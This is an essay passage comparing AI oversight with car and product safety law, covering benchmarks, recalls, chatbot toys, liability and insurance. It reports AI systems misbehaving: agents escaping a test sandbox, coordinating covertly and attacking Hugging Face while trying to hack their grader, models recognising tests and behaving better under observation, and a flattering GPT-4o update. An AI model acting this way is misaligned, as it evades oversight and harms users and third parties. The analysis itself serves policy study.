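A test can be useful even without a theory of how the thing being tested works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked. A drug trial can predict outcomes for later patients who resemble those in the trial, and a test made of realistic conversations could support the same kind of statistical claim. Stanovsky and colleagues' method of trying 20 wordings and reporting the worst score as well as the average would improve many benchmarks. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may eventually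 supply the missing theory. Researchers can already identify some of the internal activity behind an answer, but they can't inspect a model and predict how it will respond to every new question.

Stanovsky and colleagues would rather not rely on benchmarks at all. They want a human expert to oversee AI in high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, and warnings for users in lower-risk ones, such as summarising documents. Autopilot's record is a reason to doubt that experts would oversee AI well, because people are bad at supervising a machine that usually works. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise this problem and ask for research on how to keep experts from approving the AI's output without checking it.

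### A product with no fixed use

Their plan also depends on sorting AI by use. That works for a tool that reads X-rays, but ChatGPT is harder to sort because it can summarise a report and discuss a diagnosis in the same conversation.

The way people use a general-purpose model also changes after release. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent of use to more than 70 percent. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" to an extent it had not seen a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Families are now suing OpenAI over conversations of that kind.

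A crash laboratory tests cars for a short list of accidents: front, side and rear collisions, and rollovers. A developer can't list all the ways people will use a general-purpose model, but it can add new uses to its tests as it notices them.

### Testing the model without the system around it

The same model can also be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Like Kroll and colleagues, Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that safety depends on the whole system of software, people and institutions. He draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

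One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will happen. If officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and the police may then use those arrests to retrain the software. This can happen even if the developers have removed every measurable bias from the software's output, and a test of the model alone would not detect it.

Another example is the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in 2016. His Tesla was on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the highway in front of it, and the car did not brake. Federal crash investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot could therefore have passed every test of its intended functions. Dobbe's remedy is to require that the whole system either detect crossing traffic reliably or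 not run where missing a lorry could kill someone.

Dobbe also says that whoever controls a process needs four things to keep it safe: a clear safety goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an understanding of how the process works. By the Raines' account of their son Adam's death, OpenAI could observe what was happening because its software flagged hundreds of his messages, but the flags led to no action. A benchmark that scores a model's answers would not have tested whether a flag leads to action.

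### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. Someone had to write that software on purpose, but an AI model can tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it to, because test questions often look artificial.

After an Anthropic model attacked a real software project in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with newer models. They attacked less often, but they also stated more often that the situation was a test. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when the scenario looks like a test, and the replay alone can't fully separate the two explanations.

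Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The equivalent for a chatbot is to study real conversations, which the company that runs it can do but outsiders mostly can't.

### One conversation in a million

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million, at random. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in n test conversations is:

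1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

| Test conversations | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 35,200 (as many as the answers in the wording experiment) | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

The last row applies the 3/n rule from the driving example in reverse. A large company can generate three million conversations automatically, but it has to find about three bad ones among them. An automated judge that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand will also produce 3,000 false alarms.

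ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each had only one conversation a week, a one-in-a-million fault would appear 1,200 times a week, or about 62,000 times a year. The true number would probably be higher. In July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each, according to a passage from Chatterji and colleagues' paper quoted in National Review. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often over time.

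Conversations about suicide are far more common than one in a million. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, showed explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent. If that share hasn't changed, it is now about 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) adds that 0.05 percent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot.

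Suppose ChatGPT responds disastrously to one in a thousand of those 1.8 million people. That is 1,800 people a week, but only 1.5 in every million users. If each user has one conversation, a tester sampling conversations at random would need about two million of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem, compared with about 3,000 if the tester sampled only conversations with suicidal users. Crash laboratories save effort in the same way, by staging crashes instead of waiting for them to happen, but this kind of testing requires the tester to know what to look for.

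OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated scoring found that 91 percent of the responses were what the company wanted, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI had picked cases that were likely to go wrong, so the other 9 percent does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Even a perfect score on 1,000 typical conversations with suicidal users would show only that the failure rate was below about three in a thousand. If 1.8 million people had one such conversation each week, there could still be as many as 5,400 failures.

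A tester also needs to be able to recognize a failure. Two laboratories can agree on whether a steering column moved more than five inches, but when OpenAI asked clinicians to rate responses about mental health, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Congress told the car regulator to state its standards "in objective terms", and it would be hard to write a standard for good responses to suicidal people that way. A standard that requires a chatbot to show a crisis line's number would be much easier to write, though it would cover less of what matters.

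### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained how its checks had failed to catch this behavior.

The problem started in training, where the model writes answers, "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked good separately, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

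The company then ran its standard evaluations, which looked good but did not measure flattery. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but managers went with the figures over the testers' impressions.

That was a bad choice, because the training and the trial with users both treated approval as evidence of quality. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both, which made the trial much less useful as a second test.

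| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases the update to ChatGPT's users |
| April 26–27 | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback, and by Sunday the 27th sees that something is wrong |
| Late on April 27 | It changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery |
| April 28 | It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
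| May 2 | It publishes its account of what went wrong |

Users detected much of the problem. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI fully reversed the update about five days after first releasing it, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By contrast, GM took more than ten years to start recalling its ignition switches.

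But OpenAI only restored the previous version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine had died on April 11, before the flattering update came out, and his parents blame the version in use at the time. A carmaker that fixed a steering fault by refitting last year's steering would have to show that the older steering was safe, but OpenAI did not have to show this for the older GPT-4o because no regulator was involved.

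The update doesn't fit the law's categories neatly either. It resembled a manufacturing defect in that it departed from the maker's plans. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery clearly contradicted the company's published rules for its models. But every copy had the fault, as with a design defect.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and flattery, as reasons to block a release even when its metrics look good. It also said it would announce small updates and describe their known limitations. These changes are sensible, and the published explanation was franker than most carmakers' recall notices, but the company can drop its promises.

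Users can also make it hard to withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many people missed it that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. By contrast, drivers who hated the seat-belt device of 1974 had to get Congress to act.

### Models that nobody can call back

OpenAI could reverse the update because GPT-4o ran on computers under its control. Other developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately, change it and pass it on. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o episode, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things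 back."

A carmaker with a million cars on the road can find most of the owners and write to them, because states register cars. The publisher of an open model usually has no list of who is running it, and some users may prefer the faulty version. All 11 models in the wording experiment had published weights, so their developers can't withdraw the copies that gave instructions for suicide or drug smuggling.

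A website that distributes the model can stop offering it, and a cloud company that runs it for customers can switch to the corrected version. These partial remedies would probably reach many ordinary users, but not someone who has kept a copy in order to misuse it. Open models also have a safety advantage, because outsiders can examine them without the developer's permission and can often correct faults themselves. Still, a developer that can't recall a model has a stronger reason to test it thoroughly before release, and testing is the weaker part of the test-and-recall system.

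### What advocates found in the toy shop

Children's toys bring several of these problems together, because a toymaker can put a general-purpose model made for adults inside a teddy bear. The US PIRG Education Fund, part of a network of consumer groups that Nader helped to start in the 1970s, has tested toys for 40 years. For its annual report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), it bought four toys with built-in chatbots. Toymakers market such toys for children aged three to twelve, although the chatbot companies don't recommend the underlying systems for children.

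Kumma, a bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, was the worst of the four toys. The National (2025) reported that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and, in conversations lasting more than ten minutes, discussed sex in depth. The testers had brought up the subject, but the toy then introduced new sexual ideas. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

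FoloToy and OpenAI responded quickly. FoloToy suspended sales for what it called a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", according to Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended*, and PIRG said the company later changed the toy. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. A car parts supplier has no comparable power. Takata could stop selling inflators to Honda but couldn't switch off those already installed in Honda's cars.

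None of this protected children from other companies' toys. In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and helped researchers look for dangerous objects. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asked only one question would miss that kind of failure.

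PIRG's tests show what a toy can do, but not how often it does so with a real child. A January 2026 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, comes closer to measuring how often. It found that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*), though that figure also depends on what the testers chose to ask. Even so, a handful of such conversations with a toddler's bear is enough to justify an investigation. The toymaker can avoid most of the problem by giving the toy a much narrower range of topics, which is the kind of safer design that product law requires.

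The Consumer Product Safety Commission is poorly equipped to force a recall of an AI toy over what it says. Federal rules limit lead in a children's toy to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check from a sample, but no federal rule limits what a toy may say. Almost all toy recalls are voluntary, and the commission has no automatic power to order one. Child advocacy groups therefore asked big retailers to stop selling AI toys, and by December consumer advocates were urging states to ban them, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

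In November 2025, Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, which makes realistic videos from written descriptions, because people could use it to make deepfakes of others without their consent. OpenAI did not withdraw it in response.

Sora 2 is a harder case for a recall than Kumma. No parent wants a bear that explains how to find knives, but Sora 2 is meant to make realistic video, and the same ability produces both harmless clips and deepfakes. The people in the deepfakes may never have used the product, so warning its users would do little for them. Public Citizen also couldn't petition a regulator the way the Center for Auto Safety can petition NHTSA about a car, because no federal agency has a similar procedure for AI models.

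### Who hears about failures?

The flattering update affected everyone at once, and people posted the results online. A fault that affects 1,200 strangers a week in private could go on for months without anyone connecting the cases. NHTSA at least has data on cars, though it often fails to spot patterns in it.

| What investigators need | Cars in the United States | Chatbots in the United States |
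|---|---|---|
| A count of the harm | Police reports feed a national count of road deaths | No national count |
| Reports from the maker | A safety defect within five working days, and regular totals of claimed deaths and injuries | No general federal duty |
| Reports from users | A public complaints database at NHTSA | Feedback to the company, posts online, lawsuits |
| The amount of use | Government estimates of miles driven | Figures that companies choose to publish |
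| The exact product | An identification number on every car | The company's records of which version was running |

Public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news reports, so they miss most of what happens in private conversations. Belli (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that chatbots are harder for outsiders to study than social media. Researchers can collect public posts and see what an app recommends, but only the user and the company can see a chat, so researchers have to persuade people to donate their conversations. Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the effects of its algorithms, also warns against relying on voluntary access to data. Twitter cut off free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed a widely used research tool the following year.

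Belli points out that the main laws on testing AI, in the European Union and California, rely mostly on companies to assess themselves. California does require large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the law is aimed at catastrophes and loss of control, so one user's suicide would not normally count.

Belli prefers the model of European food law, under which the law defines what is safe and inspectors take samples. A chatbot is harder to sample than food, because its next answer may differ from the one the inspector checked. It would be more practical to count incidents and use. Without reading anyone's chats, a regulator could require companies to report how many conversations their own systems flag for suicide risk, how many deaths and injuries people have blamed on each version, and how much people used that version. OpenAI published some of these numbers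 in October 2025 but warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its methods would change. A regulator would have to set fixed definitions, as NHTSA does for carmakers' early-warning reports. It would also have to check the numbers, because companies may leave claims out, as Honda did with many claims in its reports.

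## Is product liability enough to make AI developers careful?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers without being asked to. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading lab, companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators.

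David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House "AI czar" until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down but ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused them of seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes another of his demands: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability".

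Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, mostly agreed with Sacks. "Don't ship the product," he told the journalist Ezra Klein (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). Huang said that companies selling unsafe products already face civil and possibly criminal liability, and that labs that can't contain their experiments should close. Klein cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Huang replied that nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products, but he supported the letter's call for outside auditors.

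Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks the choice between liability and regulation is a false one. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but points out that airlines face both lawsuits and detailed safety rules. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, dislikes Sacks but thinks he raised a key issue, because big technology companies have spent 25 years leaving other people to bear the costs of their products. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked why AI companies should get an antitrust exemption "as a reward", and proposed making them liable for whatever their bots do. He also wants the government to test advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing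 for a vote on their bill.

Sacks has some reason to worry that approval could replace liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks most lawsuits over their design. But Congress can prevent this, as it did in 1966 when it kept lawsuits alongside the new car standards. Amodei doesn't mention product liability in his three steps.

### When are lawsuits enough?

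*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an online forum post, uses the example of a steam train that throws sparks onto a farmer's field and burns $10,000 of crops a year. If the railroad has to pay for the crops, it will fit a $4,000 device that stops the sparks, but not one that costs $15,000. No official needs to know anything about trains for this to work. The post argues that liability differs from a ban because the trains keep running and the railroad decides which precautions are worth buying.

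In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when liability is enough to make companies careful. He thought liability usually has two advantages over regulation, because companies know more about their risks than regulators do and because regulators are expensive to run. But he thought regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue. He concluded that a complete solution would use both.

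Carmakers knew more than NHTSA. Ford had the Pinto's crash tests, and Takata had the real test results for its airbags. AI developers have a similar advantage, since they hold the training records and can watch their systems in use. But they often can't predict what a new model will do, which may also weaken liability. In a statement on Senator Schumer's website, Mackenzie Arnold warned that when an unexpected capability causes harm, courts may call the harm unforeseeable and refuse to impose liability. Developers will find it harder to argue that attacks by agents were unforeseeable now that Amodei, a rival's chief executive, has publicly described such attacks in his essay.

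Car crashes usually produce lawsuits because they leave an injured person, a wreck and a police report. Even so, it took an engineer working for one family to connect GM's ignition switch to the crashes. The families suing OpenAI over chatbots at least have the transcripts. Other victims of AI may not know whom to sue. Somebody who loses money to a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it, and false information that reaches millions of readers may harm each of them too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Marcus raised this problem of "wholesale misinformation" at a Senate hearing in 2023.

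It's less clear whether liability or safety regulation would be cheaper for AI. A lawsuit costs nothing until something goes wrong, while a safety rule costs money even if no accident would have happened. But lawsuits are expensive. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky estimated that getting a dollar to an injured person costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* warns that allowing any claims over what AI programs write will lead to many more, "sound or not". Regulating every business that uses AI would also be expensive, but inspecting the few companies that build the most capable models would not be. The cost argument for liability is therefore weak where the possible harm is greatest.

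### A company can lose only what it has

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is:

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is:

1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

It therefore faces a tenth of the expected loss, and this changes which precautions it will buy. Suppose it can choose between two safety measures, each costing $300 million a year:

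| Measure | Expected saving for everyone | Expected saving for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the disaster | $500 million a year | $50 million a year |
| Limit the damage to $200 billion | $800 million a year | Nothing |

Society would gain more than either measure costs, but the company would not. Limiting the damage saves the company nothing because it goes bankrupt either way. Victims may also fail to prove their case. If they win only half the time, the company's expected loss falls to $50 million, a twentieth of the harm.

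The problem seldom arises with cars, because one crash hurts a few people and a large carmaker can pay them. It does arise when the same defect is in millions of cars, as when Takata went bankrupt over its airbags. GM had gone bankrupt in 2009 for other reasons, and the new company that took over its business later argued that the bankruptcy protected it from many ignition-switch claims. An appeals court rejected much of that argument in 2016, but the families had to spend years litigating the issue.

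For AI, the gap between the damage and what the developer can pay could be much larger. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage came to $500 billion, a company worth $100 billion could pay at most a fifth of it. A technology giant could pay more, a start-up that had published a powerful model for free might pay almost nothing, and no one could sue any developer after a disaster that killed everyone.

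Liability still has some use against large risks, because a company doesn't want to lose $100 billion and many safeguards are cheap. But the threat of a lawsuit is the same for a disaster that just bankrupts the company as for one ten times worse, so it gives the company no reason to spend extra on preventing the worse one.

### Harm before anything is sold

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to hack the program grading their work. He adds that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

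"Don't ship the product" would not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Huang's separate advice to close labs that can't contain their experiments is more relevant, but it leaves open who would close them. His confidence in the market doesn't help much here either. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification. A chipmaker has good reason to do that, since buyers of a faulty chip will complain and go elsewhere. But Hugging Face could not put that pressure on OpenAI, because the experimental model was not for sale.

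Strict product liability doesn't fit well either, because it applies to companies that sell or distribute products. In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Nobody had sold the automated system to a customer. Uber settled with members of her family within weeks. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the test driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If a court had treated the crash as an accident in Uber's own operations, her family would have needed to show carelessness rather than just a defect in a product.

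A company in Hugging Face's position can sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the containment was careless. Even then, the claim may fail because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and the cost of cleaning up after a hack is mostly financial. The company could also argue that testing such agents is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. People who carry out such activities are strictly liable for the harm even if they sell nothing. That argument is promising for very capable agents, but courts have kept the category narrow, and a judge might say that better containment would have made the test safe.

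The incident at the UK AI Security Institute that same month is even harder for product liability to address. Anthropic had built the model, a government body was running the test, and the model attacked a software project that belonged to someone else. The institute reported no harm, and without harm there is nothing to compensate, however alarming the model's behaviour was. A regulator could still have investigated both organisations, just as NHTSA can investigate a wheel before it injures anyone.

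### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On September 30 Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue" agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he said, "At the end of the day, they're a product," and argued that people who make such a product recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing consumer-protection and tort law could cover some of these attacks. He said criminal law would be harder to apply, because hacking laws often require proof of intent and Congress wrote them with human hackers in mind.

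Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's main provisions. People who operate an agent would face civil and criminal liability for recklessly letting it cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, including over attempted hacking.

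The bill would close several gaps that the July incidents exposed. Neither duty depends on a sale, so a company could be liable for an agent it was still testing. Prosecutors could act on an attempt that did no damage. Executives could also go to prison, as Murphy has stressed, even if their company could never pay for a disaster. This would be a large change for developers, because the current Act expressly rules out civil suits under it for negligent software design.

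The bill's requirement of "reasonable safeguards" is a negligence standard, whereas Ohm had recommended strict liability for developers. A jury would have to decide what counts as reasonable containment in a field with few settled practices. Prison is also a severe penalty for failing to foresee something, and executives who fear it may avoid asking their staff for bad news. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that caused harm in some other way.

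Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a broader change. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters for AI agents because the people they harm will often be people who never agreed to use them.

### The case for relying on courts

Supporters of liability have two good arguments: courts can adapt old principles to new products, and companies find courts harder to capture than agencies. Ohm praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable". *MacPherson* supports him, since the judges extended the duty of care to carmakers without waiting for a statute, while the airbag requirement took 22 years of rule-making and litigation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* similarly argues that liability for software exists unless a law removes it. One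 of its examples is a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the parents of young men who had died in a high-speed crash sue over the filter's design, although no statute mentioned such filters.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, calls liability the most suitable tool for many AI risks and thinks opponents of liability underestimate the limits of federal regulation. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) also criticised the EU's AI Act and argued for relying more on liability. Regulators who write rules in advance have to guess which uses of a general-purpose model will be dangerous, while courts can wait to see which ones cause harm.

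But the long wait for a ruling is a serious drawback. Erling Larsen crashed in 1964, and four years later he had won only the right to a trial. The parents in the Snapchat case also waited about four years for a similar ruling. If Amodei is even roughly right about the next six to twelve months, the first judgment about a new kind of agent could come long after developers had replaced that agent. Marcus told Hawley in 2023 that litigation "can take a decade or more". Hawley replied that the threat of litigation works sooner. That is true when companies can predict what a court will do, which they can do fairly well for a car's brakes but much less well for an agent that escapes from a test.

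On capture, Hawley argued at the same hearing that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked Sam Altman. A company would find it hard to capture thousands of jurors who each serve once. But it can settle the cases it expects to lose, as Character Technologies did, and so keep an appeals court from setting a precedent. It can also ask the legislature for protection. In 2005, Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns.

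Something similar could happen with AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a White House framework asks states not to hold developers liable when other people use their models to break the law. Most American liability law is state law, so the administration is asking states to rule out some of the lawsuits it relies on to keep developers careful, which weakens its argument against regulation.

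### Did liability make cars safer?

The evidence that product liability made cars safer is weak. John Graham, a policy scholar, examined a series of car-safety improvements for a 1991 Brookings Institution book, *The Liability Maze*. He found little evidence that the growth of product liability had been necessary for them, though it may have brought some sooner. His statistical work also found no clear effect on deaths. In 2010, Polinsky and Shavell reviewed research on cars, small aircraft and childhood vaccines, and found no statistical evidence that product liability had made any of them safer.

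In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. In one study, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes on either side of that limit and found that accidents fell, rather than rose, after the liability ended. They suggested that pilots and owners took more care once they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer.

These studies don't prove that liability had no effect on cars. Liability grew during the same years as federal regulation and buyers' interest in safety, so their effects are hard to separate. Fear of lawsuits could account for some of the benefits that Simons and colleagues did not credit to the federal standards. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky objected to Polinsky and Shavell's emphasis on deterrence. They argued that people are entitled to hold a company to account for injuring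 them, whether or not doing so makes its products safer.

The results may also understate what liability could do for AI. Polinsky and Shavell thought product liability added little where regulation and customers already pushed makers towards safety. AI developers face less regulation than carmakers, and their customers have little reason to punish them for harming strangers. The threat of damages might therefore influence an AI lab with no safety standards to meet much more than it influences a carmaker.

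Andy Kessler, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, thinks carmakers prove that liability works. In *The Real AI Fear* (2026), he notes that BMW and Mercedes had German approval for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but paused them this year in favour of systems that a driver must supervise. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in the first kind of car and the driver for a crash in the second.

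He may be right about the motive, although he offers no direct evidence for it. But his example also shows a weakness in liability. Asking drivers to watch the road shifts the blame to them even if, like many Autopilot users, they don't watch it. An AI company could likewise reduce its legal bills without making its agents safer, by telling customers to check everything the agents do. Courts can limit this by treating inattention as foreseeable, as the jury in the Benavides case seems to have done when it held Tesla a third responsible.

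### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of disasters whose damages they couldn't afford. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. The developer would then pay before a disaster happened, while it still had the money.

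The company in the earlier example escapes paying for $900 billion of a $1 trillion disaster. At a one-in-1,000 chance, that unpaid part is worth $900 million a year. Suppose the same weakness in its systems has a one-in-20 chance each year of causing a minor accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. To make the company face the missing $900 million, the punitive damages after that accident would have to be:

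$900 million ÷ 1/20 = $18 billion

A company worth $100 billion can pay that. If minor accidents were ten times rarer, the award would have to be $180 billion, and the company again could not pay. The scheme therefore works best for dangers that give frequent, traceable warnings. The Hugging Face attack was such a warning, but a deceptive system that behaved well until it could do great damage would give none.

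A jury would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe. An estimate ten times too low or too high would turn the $18 billion award into $1.8 billion or $180 billion.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages usually require reckless or malicious conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million, an award of $18 billion would be 1,800 times its loss. The Court did uphold an award of 526 times the actual damages in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in 2007 it held that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, who would include almost all the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster. Weil's idea is probably the best way to make developers pay for near misses through the courts, but it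 would need help from legislators and a sympathetic Supreme Court.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Legislators could instead require AI developers to buy insurance, as nearly every American state does with drivers. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to check how well a lab contains its systems and to charge careless companies more. Insurance would also leave more money for victims. If the company worth $100 billion also had to carry $100 billion of coverage, victims of the trillion-dollar disaster could recover a fifth of their losses instead of a tenth.

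Car insurers can set prices because they have records of millions of crashes, and one driver's crash doesn't cause everyone else's. A fault in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, and insurers have no past catastrophes to base their estimates on. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. A law requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban, while one requiring only as much as insurers would accept would leave most of the worst losses uncovered.

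The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under its current version, the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the total available from both sources, about $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses.

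Pooling the bill for accidents gives each nuclear company a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants. A similar pool for AI would make Anthropic and Google help pay for a disaster at OpenAI, and might make them less tolerant of a rival's weak containment. The companies would also have to share safety information, which is harder for AI labs than for electricity companies because the labs compete more fiercely.

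The cap is hard to defend as a way of making companies careful, since it protects them from the largest losses. But removing it may not help much. Japanese law put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but it required only 120 billion yen of financial cover for a large plant. By 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times the required cover. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay, so the state lent it money, took control of it and kept it running.

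Neither country relied on liability to keep its reactors safe. An American reactor needs a licence to operate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every plant. They can look for problems before anyone is harmed, much as Amodei wants outside evaluators to do in AI labs.

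## Which kinds of product regulation have been proposed or adopted for AI?

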